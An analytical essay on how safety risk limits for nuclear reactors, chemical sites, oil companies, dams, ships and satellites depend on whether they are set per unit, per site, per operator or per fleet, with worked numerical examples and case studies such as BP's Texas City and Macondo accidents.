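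US safety goals start from the risk to an individual. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of death from cancer. These objectives are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the NRC uses two simpler figures instead: 10⁻⁴ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ a year for a large early release, both per reactor. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) sets out their history and derivation.

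A plant can meet the simpler frequency goals for every reactor and still miss the health objectives that those goals represent. NRC staff assumed that a large early release would kill a given person living close by with a probability of about 3%. A reactor with a release frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year therefore gives that person a yearly risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷, within the objective of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but two such reactors exceed it, at 6 × 10⁻⁷. For cancer, the staff's figure of 0.4% per core-damage accident gives 4 × 10⁻⁷ for each reactor, so five reactors on one site would reach the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

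Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a societal risk target for each site as a whole. Target 9 in its *Safety Assessment Principles* covers accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The basic safety level, which sites should at least meet, is 10⁻⁵ a year, and the basic safety objective is 10⁻⁷ a year.

| Country | What the figure covers | Unit | Yearly figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
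| United States | Core damage | Reactor | 10⁻⁴ |
| United States | Large early release | Reactor | 10⁻⁵ |
| Canada | Release above 10¹⁴ becquerels of caesium-137 | Reactor | 10⁻⁵ |
| Finland | Large release, new designs | Reactor | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Britain | 100 or more deaths | Site | 10⁻⁵ (level), 10⁻⁷ (objective) |

HSE's line for a chemical site, 0.01/N, allows accidents with 100 or more deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the nuclear level. The nuclear target is stricter than this comparison suggests because it includes cancer deaths decades later, possibly hundreds of kilometres away.

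If a target applies to the whole site, whether a plant meets it can depend on how often one cause affects several reactors. Suppose an accident at either of two reactors would kill 60 people, and a double accident 120. Only the double accident counts, because an accident at one reactor would kill fewer than 100 people. If the reactors are independent, the frequency of a double accident is 10⁻¹⁰, a thousandth of the objective. If a tenth of failures affect both reactors, it is 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the objective but still below the level.

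### A national programme of reactors

HSE published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and revised it in 1992. The report covers the risk from a national programme of reactors as well as from a single station. If 20 reactors each have a one in a million chance of a disastrous release per year, the programme's chance is one in 50,000 per year, or one in 1,250 over 40 years. A cabinet might weigh that differently from the one in a million on each licence application.

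Target 9 stops at the site and, like HSE's limit for chemical plants, puts no ceiling on the national total.

The American figures do not limit the risk from the national programme. If all 94 US reactors were at the NRC's figure of 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year, a core-damage accident would be expected about once in 106 years, though such an accident need not kill anyone. The US government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. With four times as many reactors of the same size and standard, the interval would fall to about 27 years.

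A single event can also strike several sites in a region. The 2011 tsunami hit Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, and three of its four reactors lost their normal cooling until crews restored it. The Nuclear Energy Agency reports that analysts have only begun to consider such events.

### Small modules and microreactors

Small modular reactors make the choice of unit more pressing, because a single plant may have a dozen of them. For example, one plant might have a large reactor whose worst accident kills 1,200 people, and another might have twelve modules, each a twelfth of the size, with 100 deaths per module in an accident. Every reactor, large or small, has an accident frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, and a tenth of the modules' accidents involve all twelve at once.

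| | One large reactor | Twelve modules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents with 100 or more deaths, per year | 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Accidents with 1,200 deaths, per year | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The modules have more accidents than the large reactor but a tenth as many disasters, and the average harm is the same. The two plants rate the same against a goal set per reactor. Under Britain's site target, the large reactor passes because it is exactly at the basic safety level, while the modules fail at eleven times that level. If each module's accident killed 99 people instead of 100, only the joint accident would count and the modules would pass easily. The result also depends on the guess that a tenth of accidents are shared. Modules of identical design, in one building with one control room, might share far more, and if they shared every cause they would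 behave like one large reactor.

American rules leave much of this open. The NRC announced a new licensing framework, Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. It is a voluntary alternative to the existing routes, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. Besides limits on radiation dose, it requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC finds acceptable, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants propose their own metrics, and K&L Gates notes that their risk assessments should cover how several modules affect one another.

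An earlier draft of the rule set numerical limits on a plant's cumulative risk, taken from the 1986 health objectives. The NRC deleted them because its safety goals "are intended to be applied generically" and not to particular plants. The deletion is consistent with the NRC's long-standing policy, but it leaves both individual plants and the national fleet without a fixed numerical limit on total risk. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours nuclear power, complains in *Part 53* that the rule never defines "safe enough".

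An applicant who may propose the risk metric for a modular plant has a reason to choose a limit per module. Twelve modules with a core-damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ each meet a limit of 10⁻⁵ per module, but the plant's total can be as high as 6 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC can refuse the proposal, but only case by case. It would be better for the NRC to fix the unit in advance and require the plant total in every application, whatever other metric the applicant prefers.

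Microreactors, which produce perhaps a few megawatts each, raise the problem at national scale because companies hope to place them at many separate sites, such as mines and military bases. An assessment of how modules affect each other within one plant doesn't cover such a fleet. A thousand one-megawatt reactors would produce as much power as one large reactor. If every reactor, large or small, had a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, the thousand would average one core-damage accident a century, a thousand times the rate for the large reactor. Each accident would release far less radioactivity, and if none could kill 100 people, Target 9 would never apply to any of the microreactors.

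A regulator could instead set the goal per megawatt, so that a thousand small reactors got the same allowance as one large one. Each small reactor would then need a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year. No operating record could confirm that, since the whole fleet would average one accident every 100,000 years. The goal would also be too strict if an accident at a small reactor harmed hardly anyone, so a limit on expected harm suits these reactors better than a limit on core damage.

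Reactors from one factory may also share a defect. Unlike a tsunami, a defect seldom causes every reactor to fail on the same day, so the regulator may have time to shut down the rest after the first failure. But the possibility of a shared defect makes the fleet's total accident frequency far less certain. The IAEA points out that average frequencies can still be added when the estimates share the same errors. However, if the estimate for one microreactor is ten times too low because of a design flaw, it is ten times too low for all thousand, and the fleet would have an accident every ten years instead of every hundred.

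## Companies with many sites

The main argument for limiting an operator's total risk across all its sites is that the sites share a board and a budget, so weak leadership can make several of them dangerous. Two operators with many hazardous sites, the UK Ministry of Defence and the oil company BP, worked out F-N curves and compared them with a reference line. Neither appears to have added the curves together for the whole organisation.

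### Explosives depots

The ministry stores explosives at many sites, any of which could have a large accident. In the 1990s it had reasonably good procedures for estimating the risk to individuals, but according to Hewkin (1996), in *Societal Risk*, it was less satisfied with how it estimated and managed the risk to groups.

The Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03.OME Part 2 (JSP 482)* (2019), its rules for explosives, sets out a method for assessing one site at a time. The analyst starts with a basic frequency of accidental explosion for each storehouse and adds contributions from other causes, such as aircraft crashes and explosions that spread from neighbouring storehouses. The method assumes that every storehouse is full to its licensed limit with the most hazardous munitions allowed. Models of blast, flying debris and heat then give the chance of death at each house or workplace nearby. The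 result is a graph for the site, from 0.1 to 1,000 deaths, with HSE's two lines drawn on it.

The ministry has no formally accepted limits of its own, so it borrows HSE's. Its rules compare HSE's figure for the chance of an air crash somewhere in Britain that kills more than 500 people, 1 in 1,000 a year, with its figure for the tolerable chance of a similar toll from a major hazard, 1 in 5,000 a year. The air crash figure covers the whole country, while the major hazard figure came from one locality, Canvey Island. Five depots, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance, would together equal the air crash figure, so a fair comparison would need the sum over all the depots.

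The ministry does compare its sites in another way. If a storehouse breaks the standard distance rules, the inspector can compare the risk to individuals there with the range at facilities that comply, and license it if the risk is not much higher. Only the worse cases have to go to the ministry's safety regulator. Fifty exceptions, each within the normal range, would raise the total risk, but no one would be required to notice the increase.

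The Ministry of Defence's major-accident rules also apply site by site. Under *DSA 03.OME Part 4 (JSP 498)* (2020), the head of each establishment with large stocks writes a safety report for it. The risk from explosives can be totalled nationally, since a study published by HSE (1995) estimated the societal risk from the explosives trade both at individual ports and nationwide.

### BP's reporting line

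BP involved its headquarters more directly. Ditchburn and David (2006), in *Understanding Major Accident Hazard Management*, describe a procedure that BP used in Trinidad and Tobago and required of its business units generally. The head of each unit draws an F-N curve for its major accidents and compares it with a "group reporting line". A unit whose curve is above the line has to report to BP's group management, with a plan to get below the line by an agreed date. Other units report one level lower, to the managers of their branch of the business. All units have to keep reducing the risk.

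A business unit can contain several facilities. The procedure adds their risks together, and the unit's managers look for any facility that contributes a disproportionate share. But the procedure does not add risks across business units. Suppose a company has 50 units, each with a line that allows accidents with ten or more deaths 10⁻⁴ times a year, and each at 90% of its line. Together they would have such an accident 4.5 × 10⁻³ times a year, or once in 222 years, and none would have to report to top management. A single unit at 110% of its line would have to report, although its risk is about a fortieth of the 50 units' total.

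BP probably had the data for a company-wide sum. Its British exploration business had assessed 28 offshore installations at the same time (Wendes, 1992, *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*). *Enhancing Offshore Safety* describes a later BP process for finding the main sources of risk at its offshore facilities. Headquarters may have added up the curves for its own use. The subtitle of *The major accident risk (MAR) process* (Considine and Hall, 2009) refers to the "profile" of major accident risk for a large multinational oil company, but a profile could be either a total or a list of sites.

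The reporting line rises and falls with throughput, measured in barrels of oil equivalent, which suits the view that larger activities may carry larger risks. But an ageing oilfield therefore gets a stricter line every year. If a platform is at 80% of its line and its output halves, it moves to 160% although nothing on board has changed. Ditchburn and David conclude that risk reduction has to keep pace with the decline in production. When further measures would cost more than they are worth, they suggest closing the facility or selling it, though a sale removes the danger only from BP's figures.

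### From a site to a single scenario

Companies also have to divide a site's limit among its possible accidents, because engineers design safeguards for one accident at a time, commonly using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Suppose a tank overfills once in ten years, the alarm fails to prevent a spill one time in ten, and one spill in ten ignites and kills someone. The frequency of a fatal accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ a year. If the target is 10⁻⁴, the tank needs an automatic shutdown system that fails no more than one time in ten. If the target is 10⁻⁵, the system may fail only one time in a hundred, and it will cost more.

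HSE's line covers the whole site, so using it as the target for each scenario would allow far too much risk in total. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, work out a target for a single scenario in three steps:

1. HSE's upper line allows accidents with one or more deaths 10⁻² times a year at a site. The lower line, below which HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable, is at 10⁻⁴.
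2. An existing site aims for the middle of the region between them on a logarithmic scale, which is 10⁻³.
3. The site probably has about ten scenarios of similar severity, so each gets a tenth of that, 10⁻⁴.

For an accident that kills ten people, the target is 10⁻⁵. A new site starts from the lower line instead of the middle, so its targets are ten times stricter, 10⁻⁵ for one death and 10⁻⁶ for ten. New sites have a practical reason to aim for such low risk, since HSE regards good practice as sufficient where the societal risk is broadly acceptable.

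Stanley and colleagues call the factor of ten a generic rule of thumb and expect it to be wrong in many cases. They defend it because risk assessments are inaccurate and usually conservative. The table shows what happens at an existing site where every scenario could kill one person and is exactly at its target of 10⁻⁴.

| Scenarios at the site | Total frequency, per year | Share of the site's aim (10⁻³) | Share of HSE's upper line (10⁻²) |
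| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 30% | 3% |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 100% | 10% |
| 40 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 400% | 40% |
| 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 1,500% | 150% |

A small depot with three scenarios has to buy more protection than it needs. A refinery with 150 could exceed HSE's upper line even if every scenario meets its target. The second step leaves a further tenfold margin, so a site with 40 scenarios misses its aim but stays below the upper line.

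The number of scenarios also depends on the analyst. An analyst who treats overfills from a stuck valve and from a misread gauge as two scenarios gives each a target of 10⁻⁴, so the tank's total target is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The safest check is to add up the results for all the scenarios and compare the sum with the site's limit. For accidents with more than ten deaths, Stanley and colleagues consider LOPA unsuitable and recommend more detailed calculations.

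Many companies take these targets from a single risk matrix for all their sites, and Stanley and colleagues find that its users don't always know where the figures came from. If an engineer uses a limit for the whole site as the target for one scenario, a site with ten scenarios may end up with ten times the intended risk. If the engineer instead divides by ten a figure that was already for one scenario, the company may buy an expensive shutdown system it doesn't need. Stanley and colleagues have seen two similar sites with targets orders of magnitude apart.

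### What one board can do

The first argument for an operator limit is that one board can spend money wherever it reduces risk most. Suppose a company has two sites, each with a limit of 10⁻⁴ large accidents a year. Site A is at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and site B is at 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. The company can afford one project, which would cut the frequency by 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ at A or by 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ at B. Under the site limits, it has to spend the money at A, and the total falls from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Under a single company limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, it can spend the money at B, and the total falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

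An operator limit would also make the board responsible for the result. After Texas City and other accidents, senior leaders at some companies began to supervise plant safety. *Governance of Process Safety Within a Global Energy Company* (McBride and Collinson, 2009) draws on experience of such a system in a British multinational.

### Weak management as a shared cause

The second argument is that weak management can cause accidents at several sites. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traces problems with staffing and operator training partly to corporate decisions. It also discusses budget cuts and the lessons of earlier incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland.

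At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious deviations from safe practice and apparent complacency at all of them. BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions, and it had no senior executive dedicated to the safety of its refining processes.

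The refineries differed, however. The panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington state, but a lack of trust between managers and workers at Toledo, in Ohio. BP gave its plant managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. The shared cause was therefore partly too little control by headquarters, which supports making the board answer for the company's total risk.

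On 20 April 2010, an explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists corporate governance and organisational learning among the key issues. Board investigator Cheryl MacKenzie saw an "eerie resemblance" between this accident and the one at Texas City (Insurance Journal, 2012). In both, the companies had concentrated on injury rates and neglected the hazards of the process itself. The workers in the trailers at Texas City had just returned from a lunch celebrating their injury record.

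Two accidents are weak statistical evidence about a company as large as BP, and the findings of the investigations count for more. Oil Change International's *A Failure of Management* quotes the US commission on the Macondo disaster, which traced most of the mistakes to "a single overarching failure", a failure of management. The commission also concluded that mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry, as quoted in a safety summary published by Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks. If so, the weakness was in the industry, a larger unit than the operator.

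Bad management is a different kind of shared cause from the tsunami at Fukushima, because accidents years apart don't combine into one larger accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with five refineries has a 10% chance of being badly managed. A refinery averages 10⁻⁴ major accidents a year if it is well managed and 10⁻³ if it is badly managed. If we don't know which kind of company it is, the expected frequency is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year for each refinery and 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ for all five. These frequencies, and therefore the company's expected F-N curve, would be the same if each refinery had its own separate 10% chance of bad management.

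If the refineries share their management, the first accident at any of them raises the chance that the whole company is badly managed from 10% to 53%, because bad management makes an accident ten times as likely. The estimate for each of the other four then rises to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, three times the earlier figure. If their management is separate, the estimate for the other four does not change.

This is a strong reason to inspect every site of a company after an accident at one, as the panel did, but a weaker reason to set a numerical limit on the company's total risk. Analysts often use the same standard failure rates for well-run and badly run plants. The panel also found that BP's system did not ensure that its refineries identified their hazards adequately. If all five had missed hazards, their F-N curves and the sum of those curves would have been too low, and BP could easily have met a limit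 on the sum despite the weakness the limit was meant to detect.

A company can also look for shared weaknesses without adding up frequencies. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that after the Texas City explosion, BP wrote a new policy to move trailers out of hazardous areas. A company can apply a policy like that at every site. Bulgachev, Cromarty and colleagues (2021) describe a later BP system in which staff use standard checklists to test the safeguards against nine kinds of major accident at its wells, such as loss of control of a well. Managers review the results for each rig, for each region and for the whole oil and gas production business. They can then see if the same safeguard is weak on several rigs, which a total frequency would not show.

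### Neighbours, large firms and sold plants

People who live near a plant have no reason to care what else its owner runs. In the two-site example, the operator limit gave the lower total but left the neighbours of site A with a risk above the site limit. This is a good argument against replacing site limits with operator limits, but not against having both, with a maximum for each site and a company total used to decide where to spend whatever money is left. Some people, such as a maintenance crew that travels among one company's plants, bear the risk of several sites.

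A fixed operator limit would penalise large firms. If every company were allowed 10⁻³ large accidents a year, a company with one plant could use the whole allowance there, while a company with 100 plants would have 10⁻⁵ for each. A plant that is legal under a small owner could therefore be illegal under a large one. BP avoided this by scaling its limit line to throughput. If the allowance is strictly proportional to throughput, a merger leaves the two companies' combined allowance unchanged. However, like any limit per unit of activity, a scaled limit does not cap the total risk.

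The hardest problem with an operator limit is that a company can comply by selling a plant. Suppose a company has ten plants with a total risk of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴. If it sells its most dangerous plant, which accounts for 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, its total falls to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ and it complies. The buyer owns nothing else, so it complies too, but the people around the plant face the same risk as before, or more if the buyer has less money or skill. Britain's limit applies to one company's site, so an owner can gain in a similar way by selling half a site.

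Selling an old plant lowers the seller's risk total even if the buyer runs it worse, though a specialist buyer sometimes runs it better than a large company that has lost interest in it. If a company has to cut its risk by, say, 30% in ten years, the regulator can keep a sale from counting as a cut by recalculating the starting figure as if the company had never owned the plant. This doesn't work for a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling is in proportion to output, the allowance passes to the buyer along with the plant, but the seller can still lower its average risk per barrel by selling the plant where that risk is highest.

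Contracts can divide the risk among companies without any sale. At Macondo, BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement. A regulator would have to decide in advance which company's total should include such an accident. BP is the obvious choice as operator, but Transocean's crews also worked for other oil companies, so an unsafe habit among them could have raised the risk at several operators' wells.

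An operator's total risk is therefore more useful as a figure the company must report than as a legal limit. The regulator can then ask why the total is rising, or check whether a fall came from making plants safer or from selling them.

### Dam owners

Organizations that own many dams commonly set a limit for each dam and rank all their dams to decide which to repair first. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which has more than 700 dams, compares each with a limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year and sorts them into five classes of urgency. Together, 700 dams exactly at the limit would account for 0.7 expected deaths a year. The Corps does not appear to cap the total for all its dams.

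Even without an operator limit, an owner can rank its sites and move money between them, but the order depends on what it ranks by. Suppose repairing the most dangerous dam would cost $200 million and reduce expected deaths by 0.01 a year, while repairing each of ten others would cost $20 million and reduce them by 0.004. Ranking by danger puts the first dam at the top, but repairing the other ten for the same money would reduce expected deaths by 0.04 a year, four times as much.

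The objection about neighbours also applies to dams. If an owner has 30 dams above the limit and can repair one a year, the town below the last dam waits 30 years. A town below an equally dangerous dam might wait only one year if its owner has no other dams. A limit for each dam gives the first town a claim to protection in the meantime. For example, the owner could be expected to keep the reservoir lower, which would mean less water and power.

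## Ships and satellites: limits for each member of a fleet

The number of dams an owner has rarely changes, but shipowners and satellite operators can add hundreds of units in a few years, and each new unit brings its own risk allowance. The maritime limit rises with a ship's earnings, while the American limit for falling satellites is the same for each one.

### An allowance in proportion to revenue

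The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes safety rules for shipping, judges proposed rules with a method called Formal Safety Assessment. Britain suggested the method in 1993 and IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a paper by IACS, the international association of companies that certify ships. IMO has revised the guidelines several times since.

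The guidelines' F-N line goes back to two Norwegian researchers, Rolf Skjong and Monika Eknes. Norway submitted their method to IMO in 2000, and Skjong and Eknes (2002), in *Societal risk and societal benefits*, presented it to other risk analysts. They assume that society accepts more risk from an activity it values more, and that what people pay for the activity shows how much they value it. DNV's *SAFER EURORO Public Final Report*, from the Norwegian certification company where Skjong worked, derives the line in four steps:

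1. Take a benchmark q, the number of deaths per unit of economic value in industries with good records. For crews, q is the number of deaths at work divided by gross national product in the United States and Norway, which gives 1.5 deaths per £1 billion. For passengers, it is the number of deaths on scheduled flights divided by airline revenue, which gives 8.6.
2. Multiply q by the ship's yearly revenue R. The result is the acceptable average number of deaths per ship-year (one ship in service for one year).
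3. Turn this average into a line F(N) = F₁/N, which ends at N_max, the number of people on board. Expected deaths equal the sum of F(N) over all values of N, so F₁ = qR / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N_max).
4. Multiply the line by ten to get the limit above which the risk is intolerable, and divide it by ten to get the level below which it is negligible.

DNV applied this to a typical tanker with a crew of 20 and revenue of $5 million a year. At the exchange rate of the time, the benchmark for crews was 0.9 deaths per $1 billion, so the acceptable average is 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045 deaths per ship-year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20 is 3.60, so F₁ is 0.0045 / 3.60 = 1.25 × 10⁻³.

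| Deaths, N or more | Negligible below, per ship-year | Benchmark | Intolerable above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 1.25 × 10⁻² |
| 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 (whole crew) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

A tanker whose F-N curve followed the upper limit throughout would have 0.045 expected deaths a year, or 2.25 × 10⁻³ for each place on board. If two crews took turns, each sailor's risk would be about 1.1 × 10⁻³, just above the maximum of 10⁻³ that DNV proposes for an individual crew member. The individual limit is therefore stricter than the F-N limit for this ship. The F-N limit matters more for a ship whose main danger is sinking with everyone on board. If that were the only possible accident and its frequency were exactly at the limit, each sailor's risk would be only 3 × 10⁻⁴.

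DNV also compared its lines with accidents from 1978 to 1998. Most ship types fell between the negligible and intolerable lines, but bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as ore, reached the intolerable line. DNV considers this consistent with the widespread concern about bulk carriers at the time. But the result also depends on DNV's assumption that a bulk carrier earns $2.5 million a year, half as much as a tanker, which makes its limit half as high. The same accident record would have reached only half of the tanker's limit.

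### Large ships, small ships and the whole fleet

The Dutch formula divides a national ceiling equally among installations, whereas this method divides a total in proportion to revenue. If every business in a country had exactly its benchmark number of deaths, the sum would equal the present national toll, because q is that toll divided by national product. DNV calls the result a "safety budget". However, the intolerable limit is ten times the benchmark, so deaths at work could rise to ten times their present number without any business exceeding its limit.

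Scaling the limits by revenue largely resolves the complaint that one line cannot suit ships of all sizes. Spouge and Skjong updated the passenger limits in 2015 and calculated them for several ship sizes.

| Ship | Passengers | Upper limit, per ship-year | Accidents with 100 or more deaths allowed, per ship-year | The same, per 1,000 passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small cruise ship | 270 | 0.016/N | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
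| Medium car ferry | 1,318 | 0.063/N | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Large cruise ship | 4,622 | 0.18/N | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

If 17 small cruise ships replaced the large one, they would carry about as many passengers and be allowed the same expected number of deaths. They would be allowed accidents with 100 or more deaths 1.5 times as often, though none could kill thousands. If each small ship had the large ship's limit, the 17 would be allowed accidents with 100 or more deaths 17 times as often. Spouge and Skjong also offer a simpler limit strictly proportional to the number of passengers, 5 × 10⁻⁵ × passengers/N, under which the replacement would barely change the total allowance.

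None of these limits caps the total risk from a fleet. IMO uses a table that converts accident frequencies for one ship into frequencies for a fleet, and Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) reproduces it. The rarest class in the table, "extremely remote", is 10⁻⁵ per ship-year, or one accident in the 20-year life of a world fleet of 5,000 ships. By the same conversion, if 5,000 tankers were all at the upper limit for tankers, about three a year would be lost with their whole crews, and expected deaths would be 225 a year. With 10,000 tankers, both figures would double even though every ship would still comply.

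IMO's analysts count the accidents of all ships of one type and divide by the number of ship-years. If the fleet and its accidents both double, the curve for one ship stays the same. Dividing makes sense for judging a design rule, because a rule applies to each ship, but the result doesn't show whether shipping as a whole is killing more people.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't account for the number of ships either. Between the two lines, IMO requires a safety measure if its cost per life saved is low enough. Spouge and Skjong put the threshold at about $7 million, and Germany and IACS proposed $8.7 million. Suppose a measure costs $400,000 per ship and prevents 0.1 deaths over the ship's life, or $4 million per life saved. It passes whether there are 500 such ships or 5,000. If it cost $1 million per ship, or $10 million per life saved, it would fail for both fleets, although it would prevent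 ten times as many deaths in the larger one.

Spouge and Skjong suggest that IMO could add a target for reducing yearly deaths across the industry, as road, rail and aviation authorities do, but they don't consider this essential. IMO cannot limit how many ships owners build, but it can tighten the rules for all ships when the total rises, so it is reasonably well placed to work towards such a target.

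### Revenue as a measure of benefit

The passenger limit depends heavily on figures that have little to do with ship safety, as its update shows. The original calculation used a ferry with 1,700 passengers and $14 million a year in ticket sales, or about $8,200 per passenger place. The update used one with 1,000 passengers and $50 million in sales, or $50,000 per place. Over the same period, the airline benchmark fell from 5.1 deaths per $1 billion to 0.73, because fewer people died and airlines earned much more.

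The two changes nearly cancel, so a ship of a given size has about the same limit as before. (Spouge and Skjong attribute this to lower revenue per passenger, but in their figures revenue per passenger is six times higher, and only higher revenue could offset a stricter benchmark.) Updating only one of the inputs would have changed the limit by a factor of six or seven. The benchmark is also unstable. Airline accidents killed 414 people in 2012, far fewer in 2013 and far more in 2014.

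Revenue is a poor guide to benefit in several other ways:

- A subsidised ferry may be an island's only link to a hospital, but its low fares give it a small allowance. If the operator doubles the fares and keeps its passengers, the allowance doubles, though nobody on the island is better off.
- Freight rates can rise for reasons unrelated to transport. In 2020, after oil prices collapsed, traders hired more than 100 of the world's 800 or so largest tankers to store cheap oil at sea. Rents rose, so a limit based on that year's revenue would have risen too, for ships that were going nowhere.
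- Revenue includes money that the ship passes on to others. If a tanker earns $5 million and spends $2 million on fuel, it adds at most $3 million to national product. The fuel supplier counts the same $2 million in its own revenue. If every business used its revenue, the allowances would add up to more than the national toll that they are supposed to share.
- Some activities earn a great deal with few workers. DNV gives offshore oil as an obvious limitation of the method. A platform with 100 people on board and revenue of $1 billion would have a benchmark of 0.9 deaths a year, nearly one in a hundred for each place.

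Spouge and Skjong recognise some of these problems. They prefer asset value to revenue because revenue fluctuates with the market, and for passenger ships they scale the line to the number of passengers. They recommend treating the lines as guidelines that point to possible improvements, not as proof that a ship is unacceptable. That advice seems right because the result depends heavily on the inputs.

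*Update on Risk Criteria for Crude Oil Tanker Fleet* (2023), by two researchers at the University of Ljubljana, recalculates the tanker limits each year from current revenue and accidents. For 2020, the upper limit is 1.44 × 10⁻³/N, about a ninth of the limit from DNV's figures. The study also sets a limit for oil spills by dividing the quantity that tankers spilled by the fleet's revenue. Tankers usually spill between 1,000 and 8,000 tonnes a year, but in 2018 the *Sanchi* alone spilled 118,000 tonnes of condensate, a light oil. At the same revenue, the limit for that year would be nearly 15 times as high as for the worst ordinary year. A limit based on an industry's own record therefore rises when the industry has a disaster. Skjong and Eknes avoid this by taking their benchmark from other industries.

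### Satellites that fall back to Earth

Operators of satellites in low orbits usually dispose of them by letting them re-enter the atmosphere. Most of the material burns up, but some pieces may reach the ground, and nobody can predict where an uncontrolled satellite will come down. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that the risk of debris injuring or killing someone should be below 1 in 10,000 for each structure that re-enters.

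The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they use radio frequencies, applies the same number to companies. Rules it published in 2020 require applicants to show that the calculated risk for "an individual spacecraft" is below 0.0001. *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations* (2021), by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research group, found that applicants did not have to report the combined risk or how many satellites would re-enter each year.

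If a company operates 10,000 satellites and replaces each after five years, 2,000 re-enter every year. If each is exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, together they cause 2,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.2 expected casualties a year, or one every five years. A company with 50 such satellites would also comply, but would cause only 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. If the larger company made its satellites last ten years, its total would fall to 0.1, but this would not count towards meeting the limit. If it replaced each satellite with four smaller ones, the limit would apply to each of the four separately, so its permitted total would be four times as high.

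These limits apply to expected casualties and are not F-N lines, so they give no extra weight to a re-entry that could injure many people at once. They also count injuries, so they are not directly comparable with limits on deaths.

### The forecast for 2035 and SpaceX's objection

Congress asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, how it could address the risk from falling satellites. The FAA responded with *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), which relies on The Aerospace Corporation's study. It assumes that 12 constellations (coordinated fleets of satellites) proposed by March 2021 will be complete by 2035, and estimates yearly re-entries by dividing each fleet's size by its satellites' design life. The table gives the six largest constellations, and its last column shows what the FCC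 limit would allow.

| Constellation | Satellites proposed | Design life, years | Re-entries per year | Expected casualties per year if each is at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starlink, second generation | 30,000 | 5 | 6,000 | 0.60 |
| Starlink, very low orbit | 7,518 | 5 | 1,504 | 0.15 |
| Starlink, first generation | 4,408 | 5 | 882 | 0.09 |
| OneWeb | 7,088 | 10 | 709 | 0.07 |
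| Amazon Kuiper | 3,236 | 7 | 462 | 0.05 |
| Telesat | 1,671 | 10 | 167 | 0.02 |

Together, the six would be allowed nearly one casualty a year. The FAA forecasts fewer, 0.6 a year by 2035, if debris from Starlink satellites survives re-entry. About 28,000 hazardous fragments would reach the surface each year, or roughly three per satellite. The average risk per re-entry would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the typical satellite in the forecast meets the FCC limit, and the total is high because there are so many satellites.

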